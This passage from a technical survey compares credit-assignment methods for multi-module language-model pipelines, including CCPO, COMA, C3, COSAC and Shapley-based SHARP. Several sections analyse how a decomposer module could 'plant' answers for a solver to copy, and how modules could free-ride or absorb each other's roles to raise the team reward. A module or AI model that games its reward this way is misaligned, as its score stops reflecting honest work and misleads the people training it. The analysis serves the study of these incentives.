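Any default that does not depend on the module's actual output leaves the system factored, but some defaults make learning much easier than others. When Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, returned to the bar in 2001, they looked for the default with the highest learnability. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best term to subtract is the average team reward over the actions the module might have taken:

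$$D_i^{\text{AU}}(z) = G(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\left[G(z_i', z_{-i})\right].$$

They named this the "aristocrat utility", roughly because it measures how far an action stands above the module's average. It is difficult to use in practice because the average depends on how often the module takes each action, and those frequencies change once the module starts learning from the new reward.

To avoid this, Wolpert and Tumer tested fixed defaults that approximate the average. Their agents now attended on between one and six nights a week, depending on the version of the game. The defaults were absence, attendance on all seven nights, and a fictional "average" attendance spread evenly over the week. The average default did well in every version. Absence also did well, but consistently worse than the average. Attendance on all seven nights did badly when agents went out on only a few nights, but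 came close to the average when they went out on six. A default close to the module's normal behaviour thus gives a clearer signal than removal. Removal can also bias the comparison if it puts the other modules in a situation that did not occur in their training.

In 2003, Tumer and Wolpert ran another test in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, with 100 to 1,000 agents that each controlled one faulty measuring device. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group, with the aim of making the group's errors cancel out. The aristocrat utility gave the best results after 200 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs. Its lead over a simple search grew with the number of devices and reached a factor of twenty at 1,000. Agents that received the team reward struggled to learn anything. The fixed-default version improved with the number of devices only about as fast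 as random choice did, so in this problem much of the aristocrat utility's benefit came from averaging over each agent's possible actions.

### CCPO: a difference reward for two language models

Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization (CCPO), a method from 2026, applies the fixed-default version to language models. Its main pipeline has a Thinker, which reads a mathematics problem and writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads both and writes the final answer. The two start from the same model but have separate parameters. For each problem, training samples four joint attempts and four solo attempts in which the Solver sees only the problem. The Thinker's difference reward for an attempt is

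$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

CCPO rescales $\Delta$ using its running mean and spread from earlier training, then squashes the result to between −1 and 1. It compares this value with those from other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards.

The Solver needs a different signal. Without a Solver there is no answer, so the subtracted term would always be zero and its difference reward would just be the team reward. CCPO gives it a mixture of joint and solo success:

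$$r_{\text{Solver}} = w\,\tilde R_{\text{joint}} + (1-w)\,\tilde R_{\text{solo}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_\Delta / \sigma_\Delta}}.$$

Here $\tilde R_{\text{joint}}$ and $\tilde R_{\text{solo}}$ are the two rewards after rescaling by their own running means and spreads, and $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the running mean and spread of $\Delta$. If the Thinker has been helpful, $w$ rises above one half and joint success counts for more than solo success. The reverse holds if it has been harmful.

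The table shows a group of four attempts, one for each combination of joint and solo results. In this example, joint and solo attempts have each succeeded half the time so far, so $w$ is one half.

| Joint answer | Solo answer | Advantage for both under a shared reward | Thinker's $\Delta$ | Thinker's advantage | Solver's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
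| Right | Wrong | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

This division of credit seems sensible. The Solver gets the credit when it would have succeeded without the Thinker, and the Thinker gets it when only the joint attempt succeeds. The CCPO paper argues that this matches human intuition better than equal rewards do and discourages the Thinker from free riding.

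The numbers make less sense as a learning signal for the Thinker. Its reasoning led to a right answer in both of the top two rows, but the Thinker gets 0 in one and +1.41 in the other. The difference comes from separate solo attempts that its reasoning could not have influenced. If the two solo results had been swapped, the credits would have been swapped too.

The CCPO paper proves that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average step unchanged, as any baseline does, and that it reduces noise if the solo result is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. But GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward, which is a much better baseline than zero. Averaging the four solo results would remove the arbitrariness, but this would subtract the same number from every attempt in the group, and subtracting the group mean would then cancel it. On each problem, CCPO therefore gives the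 same direction as the shared reward, with some extra noise, though it can still change how much weight different problems get.

The Solver's signal may matter more. Because $\Delta$ is usually close to zero on average, $w$ stays near one half, so solo success makes up about half of the Solver's score. If training applies that score to the solo answers, the Solver learns to work without the Thinker. If training applies it only to the joint answers, the solo part adds noise because it is another independent draw.

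The CCPO experiments also included three agents that answer logic questions separately and vote. Removing an agent only requires recounting the votes, which takes almost no computation. Accuracy on the LogiQA dataset was 45.0% with CCPO, compared with 43.5% with a shared reward. But voting exposes a weakness of difference rewards. If all three agents are right, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so each earns zero even though together they produced the answer.

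A companion method, Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), assigns credit partly from the modules' ratings of their own and each other's work. These ratings count only within set limits, and the correctness of the final answer carries the most weight. The credit is only as reliable as the ratings, which come from modules whose own rewards depend on those ratings.

### How much CCPO improved the score

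CCPO's developers compared it with ReMA, a method that trains a similar pair of models on a shared reward. They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested on 500 others (MATH500), as well as on several outside tests, including the AMC23 competition problems. These are the percentages of problems solved with GRPO as the training algorithm:

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
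|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

On MATH500, CCPO gained between 1.0 and 2.2 points. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, and each comes from a single training run, so no single gain is convincing, though it is mildly encouraging that all four scores rose. The AMC23 results vary much more because the test has only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 57.5 to 45.0 is a difference of five problems, and the other models gained four to six problems each.

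Other comparisons are less favourable to CCPO. On Gaokao2023en, a test drawn from China's college entrance exam, CCPO scored below the shared reward for two of the four models, at 41.6 against 43.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.4 against 58.7 for Qwen3-4B. A single Qwen2.5-7B model trained with ordinary GRPO beat the CCPO pair on three of six tests and tied on a fourth. The comparison with ReMA also did not match computation. CCPO generates four extra Solver answers per problem, and a shared reward might also have improved with more attempts.

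### What the Thinker still adds

To check whether the Solver had learned to ignore the Thinker, the developers removed the Thinker's text and tested the trained Solver alone on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% with the Thinker and 76.0% without it, a difference of eight problems out of 500. The developers take the higher joint score as evidence that the cooperation works. But the Solver alone also scored slightly higher than the full pair trained on a shared reward, both for Qwen2.5-7B (76.0% against 75.4%) and for Llama-3.1-8B (52.0% against 51.8%). For these two models, CCPO's small lead over the shared reward did not depend on the Thinker's text.

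The developers' results for untrained models allow a rough comparison with the start of training:

| Model | Untrained: one model → pair | Gain from the pair | After CCPO: Solver alone → pair | Gain from the Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.8 → 51.6 | 15.8 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.6 → 46.2 | 13.6 | 52.0 → 53.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 → 74.4 | 6.4 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 1.6 |

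In all three cases, the benefit of having a second module shrank by more than two thirds while the team's score rose. We would expect this if the Solver were absorbing the Thinker's job, even though the method was meant to keep both modules contributing. The comparison is imperfect because an untrained model working alone may have had a different prompt from a Solver with a blank message, and some of its errors may have been formatting failures. A Solver that can work without the Thinker may also still follow the Thinker's reasoning when it has it. Testing this would require a swap like the one Cao and colleagues used on their reader, replacing the Thinker's reasoning with flawed reasoning to see whether the Solver's answer changes.

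## Counterfactual baselines: comparing an output with others the module could have produced

Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility subtracts the average outcome over the module's possible outputs, rather than the outcome with a default output, but that average shifts as the module learns. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, which avoids this problem by using the average as a baseline in a policy-gradient update, where subtracting it does not change the average update.

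### COMA's critic and baseline

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within firing range. At every step it picks from a short list of actions, such as moving in a direction, attacking a particular enemy or stopping. All the agents receive the same reward.

During training, COMA also uses a second network, the central critic, which sees the whole battlefield. The critic learns to estimate $Q(s, u)$, the reward the team can expect from situation $s$ onward if its agents take the joint action $u$. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s part of the joint action, $u_{-i}$ the rest, and $\pi_i(u_i')$ the probability that agent $i$ would choose action $u_i'$. The counterfactual baseline averages $Q$ over the agent's possible actions while holding everyone else's fixed, and the advantage is what remains after subtracting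 it:

$$b_i(s, u_{-i}) = \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i')\, Q(s, (u_i', u_{-i})), \qquad A_i = Q(s, u) - b_i(s, u_{-i}).$$

Suppose a unit has three actions, the other units' actions stay fixed, and $Q$ is the chance of winning:

| Action | Probability | $Q$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the enemy the others are attacking | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.44 |
| Attack a different enemy | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.04 |
| Stand still | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.36 |

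The baseline is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46. The unit seldom joins the others' attack, but when it does, the large advantage of 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44 makes that choice more likely in future. A difference reward with standing still as the default would give the three actions 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The gaps between actions are the same, but none is negative.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of the agent it is evaluating. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000. A single pass through the network gives all the values needed for the average. COMA also needs no simulator, whereas a difference reward would have to replay each battle with the default action. Exact replays weren't available because StarCraft has random elements that a program can't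 easily reproduce.

### Why the average step stays the same

A policy-gradient step multiplies the advantage by the score function $\nabla \log \pi_i(u_i)$. The baseline therefore contributes $-b_i \nabla \log \pi_i(u_i)$ to each step. For a fixed situation and fixed actions by the others, $b_i$ is the same number whichever action agent $i$ samples, so it comes out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u_i \sim \pi_i}\left[b_i \nabla \log \pi_i(u_i)\right] = b_i \sum_{u_i} \pi_i(u_i)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_i(u_i)}{\pi_i(u_i)} = b_i \nabla \sum_{u_i} \pi_i(u_i) = b_i \nabla 1 = 0.$$

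The argument works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action, however badly chosen.

The baseline does reduce the variance of the steps, as the three-action example shows. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The score function for the first action's score is then 0.8 when the unit takes that action and −0.2 when it takes another. Multiplying by the raw $Q$ values gives steps of +0.72, −0.10 and −0.02 for the three actions. Multiplying by the advantages gives +0.352, −0.008 and +0.072. Weighted by the probabilities, both sets average +0.088, but the variance falls from 0.101 to 0.019.

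*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lists two purposes for COMA's baseline, lower variance and better credit assignment. By the derivation above, these are the same benefit, because the baseline gives each agent a less noisy estimate of the gradient it was already following. For role absorption, this means that if planting an answer raises the team reward more than asking honest sub-questions does, a counterfactual baseline doesn't change the average gradient toward planting.

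*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that COMA's baseline removes the noise that comes from other agents but not the noise from the agent's own exploration. The paper also derives the baseline that gives the least variance, which puts more weight on actions with a larger score function. In the example, this baseline would be about 0.48, close to COMA's 0.46, but in the paper's experiments the change made training noticeably steadier.

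The average step does not fully determine what a module learns, because each step affects which outputs the module tries next. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that takes larger steps for rarely chosen options. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs settled permanently on the option with reward 0.7, while a higher baseline with more variance led every run to the best option. When the baseline is low, even a mediocre option looks better than expected, so training reinforces whatever the learner happened to try.

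The expected reward, the kind of baseline COMA uses, also worked in these runs. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best option, and attributed the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance. In a pipeline where planting answers earns the most reward, honest decomposition is the 0.7 option, so a good baseline makes the decomposer less likely to keep decomposing honestly by luck.

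### Why COMA does not carry over to messages

A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions, but a module's action is a whole message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, so no critic can have an output for each one. Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from random samples when actions are continuous, and the same idea works for text. A program can sample a few messages the module might have written and compare their values, which it can get either from a critic that reads each message or by running the rest of the pipeline.

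COMA's method is also difficult to apply to a pipeline because later modules respond to earlier ones. COMA's agents act simultaneously, so it makes sense to change one agent's action and hold the others fixed. In a pipeline, if the solver's answer were held fixed while the sub-questions changed, every set of sub-questions would have the same value, and the decomposer's advantage would always be zero.

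This is consistent with the derivation, which requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output. The solver's answer depends on the sub-questions, so a baseline computed from that answer depends on them too. A pipeline therefore needs a baseline that fixes only the earlier messages and lets later modules respond to each alternative.

### C3: running the alternatives

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with real runs in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, later revised and retitled *The Trace Is the State*. Their method, C3, relies on a program being able to rewind a text pipeline, which it can't do with a StarCraft battle.

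C3 first freezes a copy of the current modules. It runs the pipeline to the point where some module is about to write, and keeps a record of everything up to that point, called the prefix. From this prefix it samples $n$ alternative messages by the same module. After each message, the later modules run to the end $c$ times, and the average final reward gives the message's estimated value $\hat Q_j$. The advantage of message $j$ is its value minus the mean value of the other messages:

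$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k.$$

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled two messages from the first module and four replies to each from the second. The eight final answers then supply the credit for both modules. In the Curie pipeline, one such tree might look like this:

| Decomposer's two sub-questions | Solver's four attempts | Decomposer's advantage | Solver's advantage |
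|---|---|---|---|
| Where Curie was born, and which river flows there | Vistula three times, Danube once | +0.75 | +0.33 for each Vistula, −1 for the Danube |
| Where Curie worked, and which river flows there | Seine four times | −0.75 | 0 for each |

Under the shared reward, the decomposer lost credit for good sub-questions when the solver named the Danube, and the solver lost credit for correctly answering questions about Paris. C3 corrects both errors by comparing the decomposer's messages by the results they usually lead to, and comparing each solver answer only with other answers to the same sub-questions.

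If the second message had contained a planted answer, the Vistula, and the solver had copied it all four times, the values would have been 0.75 for the honest message and 1 for the planted one. The honest message would then have received −0.25 and the planted one +0.25. C3 accurately measures the effect of planting, which is to raise the score.

Leaving message $j$ out of its own baseline makes the estimate unbiased. The other messages are independent draws from the same module, so their mean value is, on average, $V$, the expected reward from that prefix. The average of $\hat A_j$ is therefore $Q_j - V$, the true advantage. If the baseline included message $j$, it would depend on the output being judged, and the estimate would average only $(n-1)/n$ of the true advantage, or half with two messages. The proof also requires that the number of runs per message not depend on the results. For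 example, running a message until it succeeded would overstate its value.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) describes TWICE, a refinement that continues each alternative with the same random draws, so that luck affects them equally. Zhang proves in the survey of credit assignment that sharing the randomness can change how noisy the comparison is but not what it measures. TWICE works only where the tools are deterministic or the program has stored their results.

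### When the re-run is exact

Chen and colleagues call C3 exact when "the trace is the state", meaning that the saved record contains everything that can influence the rest of the run. (Exact here means correct on average, since an estimate from a few runs is still noisy.) A pipeline that only passes text between modules, like the two in Cao and colleagues' experiments, can easily meet this condition. More elaborate systems must also record any memory that lasts between steps and the decisions about which module runs next. They must log each tool or search call with its result and side effects, or else draw a fresh result from the same distribution, which adds noise.

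The comparison can fail if the record omits something relevant. Suppose a coding module deletes a file during the first re-run. Unless the program restores the file, the next alternative starts from a different version of the project. Its lower score may then reflect the missing file rather than the quality of the message, an error that more runs will not correct.

Zhang proves that hidden state can make it impossible to determine even the sign of the credit from recorded text and rewards. For example, a tool may be in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. The record omits the state, but the module always chooses the matching action and always succeeds. In one world, action 1 works in both states and action 0 works only in state 0, so action 1 is better by one half on average. In another, the reverse holds, and action 1 is worse by one half. Both worlds produce identical records, so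 telling them apart requires restoring the tool's state and trying the other action.

Feeding saved text back into a language model can also produce slightly different probabilities from continuing the original run, because of how the hardware groups its calculations. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which these differences averaged close to zero, so they should mostly add noise.

### What removing a module measures

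C3 replaces a message with others that the module could plausibly have written. CCPO, which Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, introduced, removes the message altogether. Chen and colleagues' first proposition concerns the difference between the two. Removing a message changes what later modules read, often to something they never encounter in normal use. If $V_\varnothing$ is the expected reward with the message removed, then the credit for message $a$ is

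$$Q(a) - V_\varnothing = \underbrace{[Q(a) - V]}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{[V - V_\varnothing]}_{\text{offset}}.$$

The offset is a difference between two expected rewards, so extra runs make its estimate more precise but don't shrink it. It is the same for every message at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a decomposer writes one of two equally likely messages, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and the solver succeeds 30% of the time without a message. The true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, but the removal baseline gives +0.5 and +0.3. The worse message still ranks second but gets positive credit.

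If training uses $V_\varnothing$ directly as a baseline, the offset that Chen and colleagues call a bias doesn't bias the average gradient, because $V_\varnothing$ doesn't depend on the message. $V_\varnothing$ is a low baseline in this example, and Chung and colleagues' results suggest that a low baseline can lead a module to settle too early on the outputs it samples first. The offset matters more when a program compares credit across modules or problems. CCPO compares attempts at the same problem, which should cancel most of the offset.

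The proposition also shows that the size of the offset is at most the range of the later module's expected reward, multiplied by how much the distribution of its inputs changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the solver's prompt includes the decomposer's message word for word, removing the message changes the input almost every time, so the second factor is close to 1. The offset can still be zero if the solver would have succeeded anyway.

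Chen and colleagues measured this offset by blanking the first module's message in a three-module pipeline on 150 mathematics problems. They looked in detail at the 75 problems where that message had the most influence on the later answer. In 52 of these, the sampled messages differed in value, and the offset averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the offsets ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. In 22 of the other 23, the offset was exactly zero. Part of the spread must be sampling error, since a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.125 after 16 independent runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of a blank made no detectable difference.

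The offset also contains information that C3 discards. C3's advantages average zero at every prefix, whether the module is essential or useless. If the solver has learned to work without the decomposer, all the decomposer's messages have the same value, so C3 gives each of them zero credit and the decomposer stops learning. A decomposer whose messages are all necessary and equally good would get the same credit. Removing the message would reveal the difference, provided that the solver can handle a blank in its place.

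### How well C3 ranks messages and trains modules

Chen and colleagues tested the credit against a measurement that takes more compute. They took 500 problems in a pipeline where a Reasoner guides an Actor, sampled four Reasoner messages for each, and ran the Actor four times after every message. They then trained a critic, built on a small pretrained language model, on 400 of the problems to predict the messages' values. On the other 100, they compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 new runs per message, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

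C3's ranking from four runs had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. Two separate 16-run references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best score the test allowed. These averages leave out problems where any of the estimates gave all four messages the same value. Training the critic on up to four times as many runs did not close the gap. C3 has information that the critic lacks, because it runs each test message while the critic has to judge it without seeing the results. A larger critic might also do better, but this is fairly strong evidence that a small learned critic is a poor substitute for re-running a short pipeline. In longer pipelines, C3's rankings become much less reliable.

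Training produced a large gain in one setting and a small one in another. All methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, and used eight runs per problem. MAPPO uses a central critic, and MAGRPO gives the whole team a shared advantage. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved, with different limits on the length of each message:

| Method | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
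|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 88.5 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

The 512-token results are averages over five training runs. C3's lead of 8.3 points over MAGRPO has a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 9.1, so it is very unlikely to be chance. C3's lead was not statistically significant on three other tests in that setting, although scores on two were already near the maximum and the third had only 30 problems. The 2,048-token results come from one trained model per method. MAGRPO's 2,048-token figure is from step 250, before its training collapsed and its score fell to 1.9.

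With the longer limit, the untrained model solved more problems than C3 did with the shorter one. Much of the eight-point lead therefore probably comes from learning to finish within 512 tokens rather than from better mathematics. The short limit may even encourage role absorption, though we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it did. The Reasoner is told to give concise guidance, but if it does some of the Actor's calculations, the pair has up to 512 more tokens to work with.

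### COSAC: estimating the reward instead of re-running it

C3 needs a final score for every alternative it runs, which is expensive if scoring requires a large model or a physical robot. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, tried to get similar credit from the original runs alone. Their target is the change in expected team reward once module $k$'s output $a_k$ is known, given the earlier outputs $a_{<k}$:

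$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{<k}, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{<k}].$$

COSAC estimates the same advantage as C3, which is the aristocrat utility adapted to modules that act in sequence. It groups each module's similar outputs and fits a regression that predicts the team reward as a sum of one term per module. To credit a module, it has the later modules write new continuations and scores them with the regression instead of the real grader. The credit includes both the module's own term and its influence on what later modules write.

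The estimate is accurate only to the extent that a sum of separate module contributions fits the reward. Suppose a pipeline succeeds only when the sub-questions are good and the solver is careful, and all four combinations are equally common. The best additive fit predicts 0.75 when both do well, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. The solver therefore gets 0.5 more credit for being careful even when the sub-questions are useless and care makes no difference to the outcome. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the error disappears when the regression matches the true reward, and they can add terms for pairs of modules when it doesn't. In a game where the reward depended entirely on how two actions combined, training with the additive version was slower than training with a shared reward, while training with the pair terms was faster.

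COSAC's language-model results are promising but slight. In one experiment, four small models answered ten science questions in turn and were rewarded for reaching a correct consensus. COSAC's average shortfall from a perfect reward during training was 17% smaller than that of the best alternative. On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced the shortfall by 61% relative to a shared reward, but one task supplied 81% of the gain in average reward, and the overall difference was borderline (p = 0.051). Without that task, the reduction was 24%. COSAC won on four tasks, tied on two and lost on four, so it had no advantage on a typical task.

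C3 performed less well in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments. In simulated teams of two to ten agents, where every method had the same number of reward calls, C3 did worse than a shared reward at every team size because it used some calls to score alternatives, which left fewer for updates. It also scored below the shared reward on the science questions. Chen and colleagues' two-module tree avoids many of these extra calls by using the same eight scored runs for both modules. With two agents, the simulated teams trained on the shared reward learned fastest, and COSAC's lead became clear only as the teams grew beyond four. Better credit may therefore speed up learning only slightly in a pipeline as short as a decomposer and a solver.

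## Shapley attribution: averaging over all combinations of modules

Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines change one module at a time and keep the rest of the team in place. This gives odd results when modules can substitute for each other. In CCPO's voting experiment, for example, three agents who all answered correctly each received zero credit. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide the gains from cooperation that also considers what each member would have added to every smaller team.

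### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ modules. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, and its value $v(S)$ is the team reward when only the modules in $S$ are present and defaults replace the rest. The formula assumes that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. If a pipeline made entirely of defaults sometimes succeeds, its score has to come off every coalition's value first. The Shapley value of module $i$ is

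$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} w_S\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

The bracketed term is module $i$'s marginal contribution to the coalition $S$. The weights assume that the modules join one at a time in a random order. The members of $S$ can arrive before module $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the others can arrive after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when module $i$ joins.

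*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists four properties that together uniquely determine this formula. Efficiency means that the credits add up to $v(N)$, the reward of the full team. This holds because the marginal contributions in any one order add up to the total increase from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. Symmetry means that two modules that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit. The dummy property means that a module that adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit. Linearity means that if the reward is the sum of two scores, each module's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

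When the default is to leave module $i$ out, its difference reward is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, also known as leave-one-out credit. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is the term of the Shapley sum in which module $i$ joins last, and it has a weight of only $1/n$. Leave-one-out credit and Shapley credit agree when the modules' contributions add up.

### Three agents in a warehouse

One of Garrido-Merchán's examples has three agents clearing pallets from a warehouse. Working alone, agents 1 and 2 each move 10 pallets and agent 3 moves 4. Agents 1 and 2 together move 26, either of them with agent 3 moves 16, and all three move 36. There are six orders in which they could join:

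| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **14.67** | **14.67** | **6.67** |
| **Difference reward** | **20** | **20** | **10** |

Agent 3 adds 4 pallets when it joins first, 6 when it joins second and 10 when it joins last, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.67. Its difference reward uses only the last case. The Shapley values of all three agents add up to the 36 pallets the team moved. The difference rewards add up to 50 because the agents work better together than apart, and each agent's reward includes the whole benefit of its cooperation with the other two.

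Efficiency is essential for dividing money but matters less for training. After GRPO's usual rescaling, the credits no longer add up to the team reward. A module learns from how its credit changes when its output changes.

### Redundant modules and indispensable ones

The next table gives the credit for one successful run, worth 1, in four kinds of team:

| Team | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
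|---|---|---|
| Two modules, either of which can do the task alone | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Two modules, both of which are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Three voters who are all right | 0 each | 1/3 each |
| One necessary decomposer and two interchangeable solvers | 1, 0 and 0 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

In the first team, whichever module joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of one half. Leave-one-out credit gives both zero, so training does not reinforce the useful work of either. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) similarly argues that when one model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, leave-one-out credit undervalues attempts that follow the same valid line of reasoning, whereas Shapley credit divides the value equally among them.

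The last team has the same structure as a textbook example in which two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and only a pair has value. Each solver adds value only when it joins after the decomposer and before the other solver, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Garrido-Merchán notes that averaging over orders therefore gives credit to agents whose participation isn't necessary. That may be reasonable when both solvers are doing their jobs, since training shouldn't discourage either of them.

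However, the first two teams have identical Shapley values. Each module gets a credit of one half whether the two modules each do their own part or can each do everything. Leave-one-out credit distinguishes these cases, which matters for role absorption because a module that learns its partner's job makes the partner redundant.

The dummy property also gives limited protection against free riding, because it withholds credit only from a module that adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose a solver copies a planted answer in every run but could have answered the question without the decomposer. It contributes nothing to those runs, yet its Shapley value is at least one half.

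### SHARP removes one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?*, which combines a shared reward with individual ones, calls its method SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. One language model plays both a planner and its workers, using a different prompt for each role. The planner hands out subtasks, and the workers search the web or run code. The paper gives the full Shapley formula but describes computing it as intractable in this setting. SHARP instead masks the result of one worker and checks whether the final answer is still right:

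$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the actual run and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with worker $m$ masked. This is leave-one-out credit, which doesn't include smaller coalitions, so two workers that find the same fact both get zero.

SHARP never removes the planner. It pays the planner the average positive credit of its $M$ workers, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

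$$\text{credit}_{\text{planner}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max(\text{credit}_m, 0).$$

For a team with two workers, this gives the following credits:

| What happened | Workers' credits | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right and depended on both workers | 1 and 1 | $\lambda$ |
| The answer was right and depended on one worker | 1 and 0 | $\lambda/2$ |
| The answer was right and both workers had found the same fact | 0 and 0 | 0 |
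| The answer was right, but the planner would have known it anyway | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| The answer was wrong because one worker misled the planner | −1 and 0 | 0 |

The planner earns extra for right answers that it couldn't have reached without its workers, and less if it makes calls that turn out not to matter. This measures how much the planner depended on its workers rather than what it contributed itself, and it looks like a useful defence against a planner that does the workers' jobs.

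However, this defence is weakest when the planner is much better than its workers and so has the strongest incentive to answer alone. SHARP gives the shared reward and the marginal credit equal weights of 0.9. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the planner is right 90% of the time on its own, and delegating to one worker gives the right answer 60% of the time. Answering alone earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Delegating earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from the shared reward, but the worker gets credit only if the planner would have been wrong without it. If the two results are independent, that happens in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of runs and adds about 0.05, for a total of 0.59. The reward for valid tool calls, with a weight of 0.1, is not enough to close the gap. If the planner were right only 65% of the time on its own, delegating would earn 0.73 and answering alone 0.59, so the planner's credit can tip the balance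 toward delegation when the planner is only slightly better than its workers.

In one of two runs that the paper prints in full, a worker looked up the Ashkenazi share of the world's Jewish population in 1931 and found the expected answer, 92%. With that result masked, the planner answered 85% from memory, so the worker received a credit of +1.

The other question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, so the benchmark must have accepted the guess and rejected the better answer. The worker therefore received −1 for a correct report. Mistakes in the final reward carry over into counterfactual credit, and here the planner scored higher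 when it relied on memory than when it used its worker's evidence.

### What SHARP's results show

The main experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, the multi-step question set that Cao and colleagues used for their decomposer. The closest comparison is MATPO, which trains a similar planner and workers on a shared reward.

| Benchmark | MATPO | SHARP |
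|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

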